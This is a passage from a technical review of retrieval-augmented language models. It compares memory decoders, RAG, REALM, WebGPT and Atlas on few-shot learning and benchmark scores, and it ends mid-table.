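This finding is a reason for caution about older efficiency claims, many of which rest on perplexity. It covers models of up to 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, where understanding the question better may matter more than having an additional fact. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Shao and colleagues found that retrieval let a smaller model answer more questions correctly than a larger one, but they used a model of 7 billion parameters and a much larger datastore.

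### Putting retrieval back into parameters

If the running costs of retrieval are the problem, developers can train a network to imitate the results of a search and then discard the index. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, did this with kNN-LM, which predicts the next token from the tokens that followed similar contexts in a datastore. They trained a second language model, the memory, to give the same predictions as the search without performing one. Its training loss for a context c followed by the token x is

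L = β · KL( p_search(·|c) ‖ p_memory(·|c) ) + (1 − β) · [ −log p_memory(x|c) ]

The first part pulls the memory's predictions towards those of the search. The second is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. After training, the system runs the memory alongside an unchanged base model and mixes their predictions, as kNN-LM does with the predictions from its search.

The search still has to happen once, during training. Wei and colleagues built a datastore from the 207 billion tokens of the deduplicated Pile and looked up the neighbours of every token in it. Each context vector had 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the uncompressed vectors would take up 1.7 petabytes. They reduced the vectors to 256 numbers, compressed them further and divided the index among many processors. The finished memory has 6.9 billion parameters, or about 14 gigabytes.

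Wei and colleagues combined this memory with the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. The average score on 17 tests rose from 29.86 to 37.34, just above the 37.24 of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which has 64 per cent more parameters than the combination. But the memory started from the weights of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which scores 36.30 on its own, and then trained on another 300 billion tokens, as many as in the original training. By the usual estimate, the two rounds of training took more computation than training the 12-billion-parameter model once, even without counting the search, so the method saves parameters here but not training computation.

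To check whether learning from search results helps, Wei and colleagues replaced the 1.7-billion-parameter memories for biology and law with models of the same size trained on the same text in the ordinary way. On the biology test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 4.8 alone, 11.3 with the ordinary model and 20.0 with the memory. On the law test, the scores were 32.7, 38.0 and 41.9. Learning from the search results therefore does help, at least in these fields.

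The same experiments included ordinary retrieval, with five documents in the prompt. It lowered the average score across biology, law and finance by 1.6 points for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and raised it by 3.4 to 4.9 points for the four larger ones. This agrees with the finding that very small models have trouble turning passages into correct answers. The memory raised the average by at least 9 points for every model.

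Operators can delete or replace individual passages in an external corpus and show them to users, but they cannot do this with a trained memory. They can swap the whole memory for another, such as a law memory for a finance memory, but adding new facts requires more training.

### Which facts benefit most?

A fact that appears in thousands of training documents will probably end up in a model's parameters anyway. In 2022, Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. found that models without retrieval did much worse on facts that were rare in their training text or concerned little-known subjects. Making the models larger closed this gap slowly, and retrieval helped most with these facts.

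The benefit of retrieval depends on what the model can answer from memory. Suppose the retriever finds the right passage for 70 per cent of questions and the model always follows the retrieved passages. If the model can answer 20 per cent of questions about obscure people from memory, retrieval would raise its accuracy on them to 70 per cent. If it can answer 90 per cent of questions about famous people, retrieval would lower its accuracy on those to 70 per cent. A system can avoid this loss, and save computation, by searching only when the model is unlikely to answer correctly from memory.

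Some indirect evidence suggests that the pattern still holds. In Jeripity Venkata's conflict tests, large recent models still lacked many facts that retrieval could supply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted a supplied answer more readily when the subject was little known. The tests did not compare how much retrieval improves accuracy on rare and common facts.

Storing retrieval results in parameters does not seem to help especially with rare facts. On PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues built to include little-known subjects, a memory as large as the base model raised scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points across three model sizes. On TriviaQA, it raised them by 1.6 to 8.8 points. The memory is a network of fixed size, so it has limited room, while a datastore can keep a page that mentions an obscure person once.

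The retriever still has to find that page. Embedding retrievers often fail on uncommon names, as Sciavolino and colleagues showed, and kNN-LM's neighbours usually miss rare words. If the retriever in the example finds the right passage for only 40 per cent of questions about obscure people, the gain falls from 50 points to 20. For rare facts, improving the retriever may therefore help more than enlarging the reader.

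## Why was few-shot ability still an open question before 2022?

By the end of 2021, language models without retrieval had learned tasks from a few dozen examples, and retrieval-augmented models had done well at question answering after training on thousands of them. No published experiment had clearly combined retrieval with learning from so few examples. The existing results also differed in too many ways for anyone to work out the answer by comparing them.

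### What GPT-3 could do without retrieval

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three sets of factual questions without giving it any text to consult. In the few-shot version, the prompt contained 64 questions with their answers. They listed the results beside those of systems fine-tuned on full training sets:

| System | Examples of the task | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
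| GPT-3 | 0 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3 | 1 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3 | 64 | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, closed-book | Full training set | 34.5 | 37.4 | 50.1 |
| RAG | Full training set | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |

With 64 examples, GPT-3 beat RAG on TriviaQA, came within four points of it on WebQuestions, and trailed by almost 15 points on Natural Questions.

Sixty-four questions and answers cannot contain the answers to thousands of others, so GPT-3 must have had those facts in its parameters. The examples probably helped mainly by showing what kind of answer was wanted. Brown and colleagues suspect that the style of Natural Questions and WebQuestions was unfamiliar to GPT-3. That would explain why the examples doubled its score on Natural Questions and almost tripled it on WebQuestions, but added only seven points on TriviaQA.

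Scores also rose steadily with model size. Given 64 examples, the GPT-3 models scored 1.7 on Natural Questions at 125 million parameters, 13.2 at 2.7 billion, 21.0 at 13 billion and 29.9 at 175 billion. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may absorb more knowledge.

A result from DeepMind's Gopher fits this explanation, even though Gopher was larger than GPT-3. Given one example, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 20.1 on Natural Questions, while GPT-3 scored 23.0. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) suggests that GPT-3 did better because it had trained on 50 per cent more examples from Wikipedia. If so, the facts a model had learned mattered more than its size. But nobody tested this, and Gopher also lost points for adding information to correct answers, which exact-match scoring counts as errors.

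GPT-3's TriviaQA score is less certain than the others. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* raises the possibility that GPT-3's web training text contained most of the test questions and their answers. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test material from that text, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

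### The missing result

GPT-3 and RAG differ in more than retrieval. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and RAG has 626 million. GPT-3 had 64 examples in its prompt, whereas RAG updated its weights using 79,169 training questions. RAG's lead on Natural Questions could come from retrieval, from the additional examples, or from both.

Comparing models of similar size is more informative. The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions for models with 626 to 760 million parameters.

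| | 64 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 7.9 (GPT-3, 760 million) | 29.8 (T5, 738 million) |
| With retrieval | No result | 44.5 (RAG, 626 million) |

Training on the full set instead of 64 examples raised the score by about 22 points without retrieval, and adding retrieval then raised it by about another 15. If retrieval helped as much with only 64 examples, a small model would score about 23. If 64 examples are too few for a model to learn to use passages, retrieval would add nothing and the score would stay near 8. If the model can already use passages and needs the examples only to learn the form of the answers, the score could approach 44. The existing results were consistent with any score in this range.

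### How much supervision did retrieval models have?

Guu and colleagues fine-tuned REALM on about 79,000 questions for Natural Questions, 3,000 for WebQuestions and 1,000 for CuratedTREC. Even the smallest of these sets is about 16 times the size of a 64-example training set.

Lewis and colleagues' version of CuratedTREC had only 635 training questions, but for this dataset and WebQuestions they started from the RAG model they had already fine-tuned on Natural Questions. RAG's retriever came from DPR, which had been trained on questions with marked passages. For fact checking on FEVER, RAG needed no marked evidence but trained on 145,450 labelled claims.

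Lewis and colleagues also tested RAG with other retrievers, which gives some idea of how much the borrowed training mattered. These are exact-match scores on development questions:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | CuratedTREC |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, with its query encoder trained further alongside the reader | 44.0 | 53.4 |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 52.6 |
| BM25 | 31.8 | 33.8 |

Training the retriever further raised the score on CuratedTREC by 0.8 points, or one question in a development set of 134. Using DPR instead of BM25 raised it by about 19 points. The retriever's advantage over word matching therefore came almost entirely from human labels for other datasets. This leaves open how well RAG would do on a new kind of task that has no such labels. It also suggests that a good retriever may not need to adapt to each task, which would make few-shot learning easier.

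REALM offers better evidence on this point, because its retriever learned from unlabelled text. Guu and colleagues compared it with ORQA, which had the same fine-tuning on the same questions but no joint pre-training. REALM's best scores were 7.1 points higher on Natural Questions, 4.3 higher on WebQuestions and 16.7 higher on CuratedTREC. The largest gain was on the smallest dataset, but three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the gain on WebQuestions was smaller than on the much larger Natural Questions.

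Models built to predict running text provided even less evidence about learning tasks. Borgeaud and colleagues wanted RETRO to separate two benefits of a larger network, more computation and more memorised text. That aim is close to the question of few-shot learning, but they mainly tested how well RETRO predicted text. They fine-tuned it for 25,000 steps before measuring its score on Natural Questions.

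Guu and colleagues point out that nobody had fine-tuned kNN-LM for particular tasks. They suggest this is because kNN-LM predicts from stored examples, so for a labelled task it could use only labelled examples, which don't contain the general knowledge the task requires.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

Large training sets can also raise scores by containing paraphrases of many test questions, which a few examples cannot do. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets by hand. The training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer for 32.5 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions, 33.6 per cent from TriviaQA and 27.5 per cent from WebQuestions. In Natural Questions, for example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is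 in the test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the training set. Many more test questions had an answer that appeared somewhere in the training set, from 58 per cent in WebQuestions to 72 per cent in TriviaQA.

They then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions from Natural Questions. The last row shows the scores of a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

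| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Answer new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, with additional pre-training | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying from the training set | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying program did as well as BART, although it can only repeat stored answers. With 64 stored questions instead of 79,000, it would get almost nothing right. Any system whose score comes partly from repeated questions would also lose that part of its score in a few-shot test.

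The results for questions with new answers (right-hand column) are more encouraging for retrieval. RAG scored 24.8 and T5 scored 9.4, although T5 has about 18 times as many parameters. RAG had evidently learned something about using passages that carried over to facts outside its training questions, but it learned this from a large training set.

Memorisation is only part of the reason scores are lower on new questions than on repeated ones. Answers that recur in the training set are often well-known people, countries or numbers, so questions with those answers may be easier anyway. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) provides a rough check, using a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on only 256 TriviaQA questions. This model had little opportunity to memorise the training set, yet it scored 75.9 on test questions with a paraphrase in the full training set and 39.0 on those with new answers.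 UnitedQA-E, a retrieval system trained on far more TriviaQA questions, scored 89.3 and 44.3. The gap was 37 points for GPT-3 and 45 for UnitedQA-E, so much of UnitedQA-E's gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions. This estimate is too high if GPT-3's pretraining data included the repeated questions from trivia websites.

### Practical obstacles

Several features of the existing models would have made a few-shot test difficult even for researchers who wanted to run one.

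Most reader models, including those of REALM and RAG, were much smaller than the models known to learn from a prompt. GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage, suggest that small models may not benefit from examples. Brown and colleagues compared the ordinary test with a fill-in-the-blank version that included examples. With the examples, the largest model's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent, while the 125-million-parameter model's fell from 42.7 to 22.0 per cent. An encyclopedia would not help much with this task, so a lack of facts does not explain the small model's decline.

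Some readers could not have followed a prompt. The readers in REALM and DPR are extractive, meaning they answer by selecting a stretch of text from a passage. They cannot label a claim as false or translate a sentence unless the required words appear in a passage. They also need many examples to learn even the task they were built for. *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection* (2021) compared several such readers using F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. With 16 training examples, the best ordinary reader scored 18.2.

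The same work showed that better pre-training could overcome much of this weakness. Its model, Splinter, is pre-trained on unlabelled passages in which one occurrence of a repeated phrase is hidden, and it learns to find another occurrence. Splinter scored 54.6 with 16 examples and 72.7 with 128, and at 128 the other readers were still 17 to 30 points behind. With 1,024 examples, its lead over the best of them was only 5 points. A small reader can therefore learn to find answers from few examples if its pre-training resembles the task. But Splinter did not have to search a large corpus.

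GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens was another obstacle. If a short question with its answer takes about 20 tokens and a 100-word passage about 130, then 64 examples with one passage each take

64 × (20 + 130) = 9,600 tokens

or almost five times the limit. Only 12 such examples would fit beside a test question with its own passage. Leaving the passages out of the examples reduces them to 1,280 tokens, with room for about five passages for the test question. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) later used this compromise because of the length limit, and retrieval still improved GPT-3's answers on all three question sets tested. But the examples then give no demonstration of how to use a passage.

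It was also unclear what the system should search for. If the retriever embeds the whole prompt, the vector reflects 64 unrelated questions as well as the one that needs an answer. Searching with only the final question avoids this, but the system then has to identify where that question begins. RETRO makes the problem worse because it searches with each successive block of 64 tokens. With examples of about 20 tokens, one block would contain roughly three questions, and its boundary might fall in the middle of one. Borgeaud and colleagues had avoided this for single questions by padding the input, but a prompt full of examples is harder to align with the blocks.

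Finally, a few examples may contain too little information to train a retriever. Before fine-tuning, REALM's top five passages contained the answer to only 38.5 per cent of questions. At that rate, about 25 of 64 training examples would come with a passage containing the answer, and the retriever could learn little from the rest. Freezing the retriever would avoid this problem only if it already worked well on the new task.

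### Does the knowledge have to be in the parameters?

Besides these practical problems, there was a more basic uncertainty about why large models learn from few examples. Izacard and colleagues say that as models and their training sets grow, the models can carry out more complex reasoning and memorise more information. It is easy to see why better reasoning would help a model generalise from a few examples, but much less clear that it also needs the memorised information.

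One hypothesis is that few-shot learning depends on storing a lot of knowledge in a model's parameters. The most direct support was that the best few-shot results came from models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The hypothesis is also plausible because, if a prompt works by helping a model recognise a task from its pre-training, a model that has absorbed more text will recognise more tasks. A model also needs knowledge to understand the input. To understand "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", for example, it has to recognise that Max is a cartoon character and that the question asks for an actor. Retrieval can supply the actor's name, but a system that misunderstands the question may never find the right passage.

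The competing hypothesis is that a model can leave most facts to an external corpus and still generalise. To answer a question from a passage, a model has to understand both, but it doesn't need to have memorised the answer. A few examples might then be enough to teach it the form of the task, while the corpus supplies the facts. If GPT-3 really outscored Gopher because it had trained on more of Wikipedia, access to Wikipedia might provide much the same advantage. RAG's lead over T5 on questions with new answers also suggests this.

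Researchers could not use results from closed-book models to choose between these hypotheses, because larger models both stored more facts and had better skills. Few-shot learning might also have required a large network for reasons unrelated to facts. The LAMBADA results suggest this may be true of learning from a prompt. In that case, a small retrieval-augmented model could fail even if its corpus contained all the facts it needed.

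### Evidence from BERT with retrieved text

In an early experiment, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model could use retrieved text without any training on the task. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, they gave BERT-large sentences with a missing word, such as a person's place of birth, from LAMA, a collection of facts whose answers are all single tokens. They used DrQA's word-matching retriever to find a paragraph for each sentence and placed it in BERT's input, without fine-tuning the model. The table shows how often BERT's most probable word was correct.

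| Text added to the question | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| First paragraph from the retriever | 42.8 |
| Wikipedia text chosen for the fact | 63.6 |
| Text about a different subject, with a wrong answer | 30.0 |

DrQA, whose reader had been trained on SQuAD questions, scored 27.2. Retrieval therefore let BERT do better without such training, although the sentences suited BERT, which had learned by filling in missing words.

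The clearest case was dates of birth. BERT gave the correct date for only 1.4 per cent of people without added text, but for 98.1 per cent with the chosen Wikipedia text, so it could find dates in a passage even though its parameters held hardly any of them. With the paragraphs the retriever found, the figure was 43.1 per cent, so the main difficulty was finding the right text.

BERT also coped well with irrelevant text, but only when the input marked the question and the paragraph as separate segments. Without that separation, misleading paragraphs lowered its score by 12.4 points instead of 0.5. Petroni and colleagues suggest that BERT coped because its pre-training had taught it to judge whether one piece of text followed another. It classified only 10 to 14 per cent of the misleading paragraphs as belonging with the question, compared with about 90 per cent of the retrieved ones. RoBERTa,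 a similar model pre-trained without this task, was more easily misled.

These results support the hypothesis that facts can be stored outside a model's parameters, but they cover only part of few-shot learning. BERT received no examples and did not have to learn a new kind of task. Every answer was a single token, and the input was limited to 512 tokens. A model that can fill in a blank using a paragraph might still be unable to learn to check facts or answer exam questions from 64 examples.

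### Evidence from WebGPT

WebGPT, which OpenAI released in December 2021, came closer to a few-shot test. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to use a text-based web browser. At each step, the model received a summary of the question and the current page, and responded with a command, such as searching with Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on its quotations. The model wrote its own search queries instead of using the whole prompt, which would have made a poor query. Each step began with a fresh prompt, which kept the input short.

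However, WebGPT needed a lot of human help to learn this. GPT-3 had not been trained on the browser's commands, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using it. For the best version, they also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. More than 90 per cent of the demonstrations used questions from ELI5, the Reddit dataset that Krishna and colleagues had also used. On ELI5 questions, human judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time.

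The few-shot evidence comes from a smaller experiment on TriviaQA. The researchers used the version of WebGPT trained only on demonstrations. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to turn WebGPT's long answers into short ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same 256 questions without WebGPT's output.

| System | All questions | Answer not in the full training set |
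|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 256 questions | 58.7 | 39.0 |
| GPT-3 with WebGPT, 256 questions | 69.5 | 52.4 |
| UnitedQA-E, many more training questions | 68.9 | 44.3 |

Browsing raised the score by almost 11 points overall and by 13 on questions with new answers. With few TriviaQA questions to learn from, the combination slightly outperformed UnitedQA-E. These results are good evidence that retrieval can help when a model has few examples of a task, and that a skill learned on one kind of question can transfer to another.

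The WebGPT experiment doesn't establish that a retrieval-augmented model can learn from few examples in general. The 6,000 demonstrations included 143 for TriviaQA questions, so WebGPT was trained on some TriviaQA questions in addition to the 256. It also searched the live web, though without trivia websites, and used far more computation than UnitedQA-E. Most importantly, it had 175 billion parameters, so the experiment suggests that retrieval can add to the knowledge stored in a very large model, but not that it can replace that knowledge.

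### What would have settled the question?

A decisive experiment would have given the same language model the same 64 examples, with and without retrieval. The model would have to be much smaller than GPT-3, so that it could not store nearly as many facts. Its retriever would have to learn from unlabelled text, because marked passages from other question sets would add supervision. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different sets of 64 examples, since a lucky selection can raise the score. They would need to include tasks other than question answering and check the corpus for leaked test questions.

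If a small model with retrieval matched a very large one without it, that would show that few-shot learning on those tasks does not require storing a vast number of facts in the parameters. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the retriever might have missed the right passages, or the network might have been too small to learn from the examples for reasons unrelated to storing facts. Testing the same model with passages known to contain the answer would help separate these explanations.

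Fine-tuning and prompting also need separate tests, because success with one would not show that the other works. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned their model, Atlas, in the first broad test of few-shot learning with retrieval. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind instead put both the examples and the retrieved text in the prompt of an unchanged model.

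## Could a retrieval-augmented model learn a task from 64 examples?

Atlas, which Meta released in August 2022, learned to answer factual questions from 64 examples and beat a language model about 50 times its size. It combines a Contriever retriever with a T5 reader that uses the Fusion-in-Decoder design. Izacard and colleagues trained these two parts together on unlabelled text before giving the model any task. They used a 3-billion-parameter version to measure how much the model's performance depended on this joint training.

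### Learning to use passages before learning the task

Izacard and colleagues prepared several versions of the model and fine-tuned each on 64 or 1,024 examples of three KILT tasks: Natural Questions, FEVER, and Wizard of Wikipedia. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the model writes the next reply in a conversation and is scored by word overlap with a human reply.

| Version | Natural Questions, 64 examples | Natural Questions, 1,024 | FEVER, 64 | FEVER, 1,024 | Wizard of Wikipedia, 64 |
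|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 6.5 | 10.7 | 59.0 | 75.3 | 14.1 |
| Retrieval added only at fine-tuning | 9.0 | 9.9 | 67.0 | 78.3 | 14.1 |
| Reader pre-trained with passages, retriever fixed | 39.9 | 45.3 | 72.4 | 90.0 | 14.3 |
| Reader and retriever pre-trained together | 45.0 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 90.2 | 15.0 |

On Natural Questions, the model with retrieval scored 9.0 without additional pre-training and 39.9 with it. Both versions began with the same retriever and the same T5 weights, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the low score. Additional pre-training alone doesn't explain the high score, because a version without retrieval trained on the same text and scored only 6.5. Apparently the reader had to learn how to use retrieved passages, and 64 questions were too few for that.

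Even 1,024 questions were too few for the version without joint pre-training, whose score rose only from 9.0 to 9.9. Earlier Fusion-in-Decoder models had learned to use passages by training on the full set of about 79,000 questions. Ordinary T5 pre-training gives the model one damaged text at a time, so the model gets no practice finding a useful sentence among 20 passages. In this experiment, joint pre-training gave the reader that practice on 640,000 pieces of text, without any labels.

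The quality of the passages retrieved during pre-training also mattered. Izacard and colleagues pre-trained two versions on the same Wikipedia text, one retrieving passages from Wikipedia and the other from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Both then retrieved from Wikipedia during fine-tuning and testing. With 64 examples of Natural Questions, the version pre-trained with Wikipedia passages scored 42.7 and the other scored 32.9. The web passages were probably less relevant to the Wikipedia text, so the reader learned to rely on them less. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that worse retrieval during fine-tuning made readers rely more on memory. On FEVER, however, the version pre-trained with web passages did slightly better (72.1 against 69.7).

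The benefit of also training the retriever during pre-training is less certain. Four training objectives gave scores from 40.9 to 45.0 on Natural Questions, all above the 39.9 of the fixed retriever, but none was consistently best across the tasks. With 1,024 examples, the fixed retriever did just as well. Scores also vary by chance. What appears to be the same configuration scored 45.0 on Natural Questions and 77.0 on FEVER in one experiment, and 42.7 and 69.7 in another. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, though a 31-point difference is far too large to be noise. Izacard and colleagues likewise concluded that joint pre-training mainly improves the reader.

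Before 2022 there were two hypotheses about few-shot learning: that it requires storing many facts in the parameters, and that most of the facts can be in an external corpus. This experiment strongly supports the second for factual questions. After training on the same number of examples, a model answered only 6.5 per cent of them from its parameters alone, but 45 per cent with a corpus. However, the corpus was of little use until the reader had learned to use it.

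### What happens in joint pre-training

Each training step starts with text in which markers replace about 15 per cent of the content, in stretches averaging three tokens. The retriever uses this text as its query and returns 20 passages, excluding the one the text came from, as in REALM. The reader uses these passages to fill the gaps and learns from its ordinary prediction loss, while the retriever learns through perplexity distillation.

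Izacard and colleagues tried two other exercises: continuing a text from its first half, and writing a section of a Wikipedia article from the article and section titles. With 64 examples, filling gaps worked slightly better on average, scoring 42.4 against 40.1 and 40.8 for the other two. They chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than two of the other objectives and needed less computation than the third.

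The final models trained for 10,000 steps with 128 pieces of text per step. The text and the passages came from both Wikipedia and Common Crawl. The system rebuilt the index every 2,500 steps and re-ranked the top 100 passages between rebuilds.

Atlas's starting weights matter for the claim that it learns from few examples. The original T5 was trained on labelled tasks as well as unlabelled text, so using it could have given Atlas earlier training in answering questions. Izacard and colleagues therefore used a later version of T5 that was trained only on unlabelled text. Contriever was also trained without labels. This means Atlas had no training on labelled examples before fine-tuning, unlike RAG, whose retriever was trained on thousands of questions with marked passages.

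### Fine-tuning with 64 examples

For question answering, the input contains the question, the word "answer" and the kind of marker that replaced missing text in pre-training, so the model answers by filling a gap, as it did in pre-training. Splinter, the small reader that learned from 16 examples to find answers, had benefited from a similar match between pre-training and task.

Atlas trains for 30 steps with 32 examples in each, so it sees each of the 64 examples about 15 times. It retrieves 40 passages per question. The reader's weights all change, but in the retriever only the query encoder does. Izacard and colleagues compared this with other ways of fine-tuning the retriever, again with the 3-billion-parameter model:

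| Parts of the retriever that change in fine-tuning | Natural Questions, 64 examples | Natural Questions, 1,024 | FEVER, 64 | FEVER, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 38.0 | 72.0 | 89.3 |
| Query encoder | 45.0 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 90.2 |
| Both encoders, with re-ranking | 44.2 | 47.1 | 75.4 | 88.9 |
| Both encoders, with a full index update | 44.3 | 47.0 | 73.2 | 89.7 |

Sixty-four questions were therefore enough to improve the retriever considerably, even without marked passages. Joint pre-training had probably made its initial results good enough to learn from. The retriever had to adjust from queries that were damaged paragraphs to queries that were short questions, and such a general change may not take many examples to learn.

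Training both encoders became worthwhile on Natural Questions with 1,024 examples. With 64, training only the query encoder worked at least as well, perhaps because updating fewer parameters makes the model less likely to overfit.

Fine-tuning on this scale is practical outside a large laboratory, though not on an ordinary computer. In a walk-through from January 2023, Izacard and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 questions in 31 steps, using eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two processors were enough with a heavily compressed index, but the model was somewhat less accurate.

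### Factual questions

The largest Atlas has 11 billion parameters. Izacard and colleagues compared it with four language models without retrieval, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that is smaller than Gopher but trained on more text. Atlas was fine-tuned on 64 examples, while the other models received 64 examples in their prompts. TriviaQA has a filtered test set, which researchers commonly use for open-domain question answering, and an unfiltered one with hidden answers.

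| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, filtered | TriviaQA, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 29.9 | – | 71.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 28.2 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 35.5 | 64.6 | 72.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 39.6 | – | 81.4 |
| Atlas | 11 billion | 42.4 | 74.5 | 84.7 |

Atlas leads PaLM by about three points on each test where both have scores. The lead grows to 5.5 points on Natural Questions if Atlas uses a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018.

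Smaller versions of Atlas, all with the 2018 copy, also did well:

| Parameters in the reader | Natural Questions, 64 examples | Natural Questions, full training set | TriviaQA (filtered), 64 examples | TriviaQA (filtered), full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 27.0 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 71.8 |
| 770 million | 35.4 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 74.9 |
| 3 billion | 41.3 | 63.4 | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| 11 billion | 45.1 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 78.0 |

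The second row gives a result that was missing before 2022, the score of a model with roughly 700 million parameters, retrieval and 64 examples. The model scored 35.4, which is 27.5 points above GPT-3 at the same size. With the full training set of 79,000 examples, Atlas scored 60.8 and the closed-book T5 of similar size scored 29.8, a gap of 31 points. Retrieval thus seems to have helped almost as much with 64 examples as with 79,000, though the first comparison is with GPT-3 and the second is with T5.

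Model size still mattered. Increasing it from 220 million to 11 billion parameters added 18 points on Natural Questions with 64 examples, but only 10 with the full training set. If the network only copied facts from the corpus, a small reader should have scored closer to a large one. A larger reader may understand questions and passages better, or it may remember more facts, but the scores aren't enough to tell which. Remembering more facts would give the first hypothesis some support.

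### Fact checking and other tasks

On the original version of FEVER, which has three possible labels, Atlas scored 56.2 per cent after training on five examples of each label. Gopher scored 51.1 with 15 examples in its prompt. Atlas reached 64.3 with 64 examples and 78.0 with the full training set. The 64 examples were drawn at random from a training set with more supported claims than refuted ones, but the test set is balanced. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from learning the wrong proportions.

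In the KILT results, 64 examples substitute for a full training set better on some tasks than on others. The table gives the 11-billion-parameter model's test scores. AIDA tests entity linking, and Zero Shot RE and T-REx test slot filling.

| Task | 64 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (two labels) | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Zero Shot RE | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 84.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.7 | 50.6 |
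| Natural Questions | 43.6 | 61.3 |
| AIDA | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| T-REx | 58.9 | 85.1 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 15.5 | 21.6 |

On FEVER, Atlas with 64 examples came within 2.5 points of three earlier systems trained on the full training set. On T-REx, it scored 26 points lower than it did with full training. The corpus held the same facts at both training sizes, so with 64 examples the model must not have fully learned how to find the relevant passage or give the answer in the expected form. The kind of task doesn't explain the T-REx gap by itself, because Zero Shot RE is also slot filling and its gap was only six points. Neither hypothesis predicts this pattern. Storing facts outside the parameters evidently does not make every task easy to learn.

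The KILT scores also depended on more than 64 labelled examples, because Izacard and colleagues checked the model against the development set every five steps and kept the best version. For the original Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they stopped after 30 steps, so those results are a stricter test of learning from 64 examples.

### Exam questions

The results were different on MMLU, which covers 57 exam subjects. In the usual five-shot test, Izacard and colleagues trained a separate Atlas model for each subject on five questions. They used another set of exam questions to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, so that these choices didn't depend on MMLU.

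Atlas answers by choosing the most probable of the letters A to D, and it favoured some letters whatever the options were. Izacard and colleagues reduced this bias by running each question four times, moving every option one letter along each time, and adding up the probabilities:

score(a) = Σ_z p(a | q, z)

Here a is an answer option, q is the question and z is one of the four arrangements. Each option appears once beside each letter, so an unfair preference for A helps all of them about equally. The correction made a large difference when there were few examples:

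| Examples | Usual scoring | Scoring with four arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 47.1 |
| 5 in each subject, separate models | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| 5 in each subject, one model trained on all 285 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| About 95,000, including other exam sets | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Five examples per subject seem to add 6.6 points with the usual scoring, but only 0.8 with the correction. Most of Atlas's gain therefore came from reducing its letter bias rather than from better answers. Across five runs of a similar test, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.5, so even the 0.8 could be chance. Training one model on all 285 examples produced a real improvement, but that is far more examples than "five-shot" usually means.

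Whether Atlas beats GPT-3 also depends on the correction. GPT-3 scored 43.9 with five examples in its prompt. Atlas is half a point behind with the usual scoring and four points ahead with the correction, which Izacard and colleagues did not apply to GPT-3. Gopher scored 60.0 and Chinchilla 67.5. Chinchilla is almost 20 points ahead of Atlas's corrected score and leads in all four groups of subjects, from the humanities to science and mathematics.

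This is inconclusive evidence that few-shot learning needs a large store of knowledge in the parameters. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 by almost 24 points with fewer than half the parameters, so the number of parameters alone does not determine performance. Chinchilla had trained on much more text, from which it could have learned facts, reasoning skills or both.

Results for individual subjects give a better idea of what retrieval contributed. The table compares Atlas with a closed-book T5 of the same size. Both models were trained on the 285 examples and scored in the usual way.

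| Subject | T5 | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
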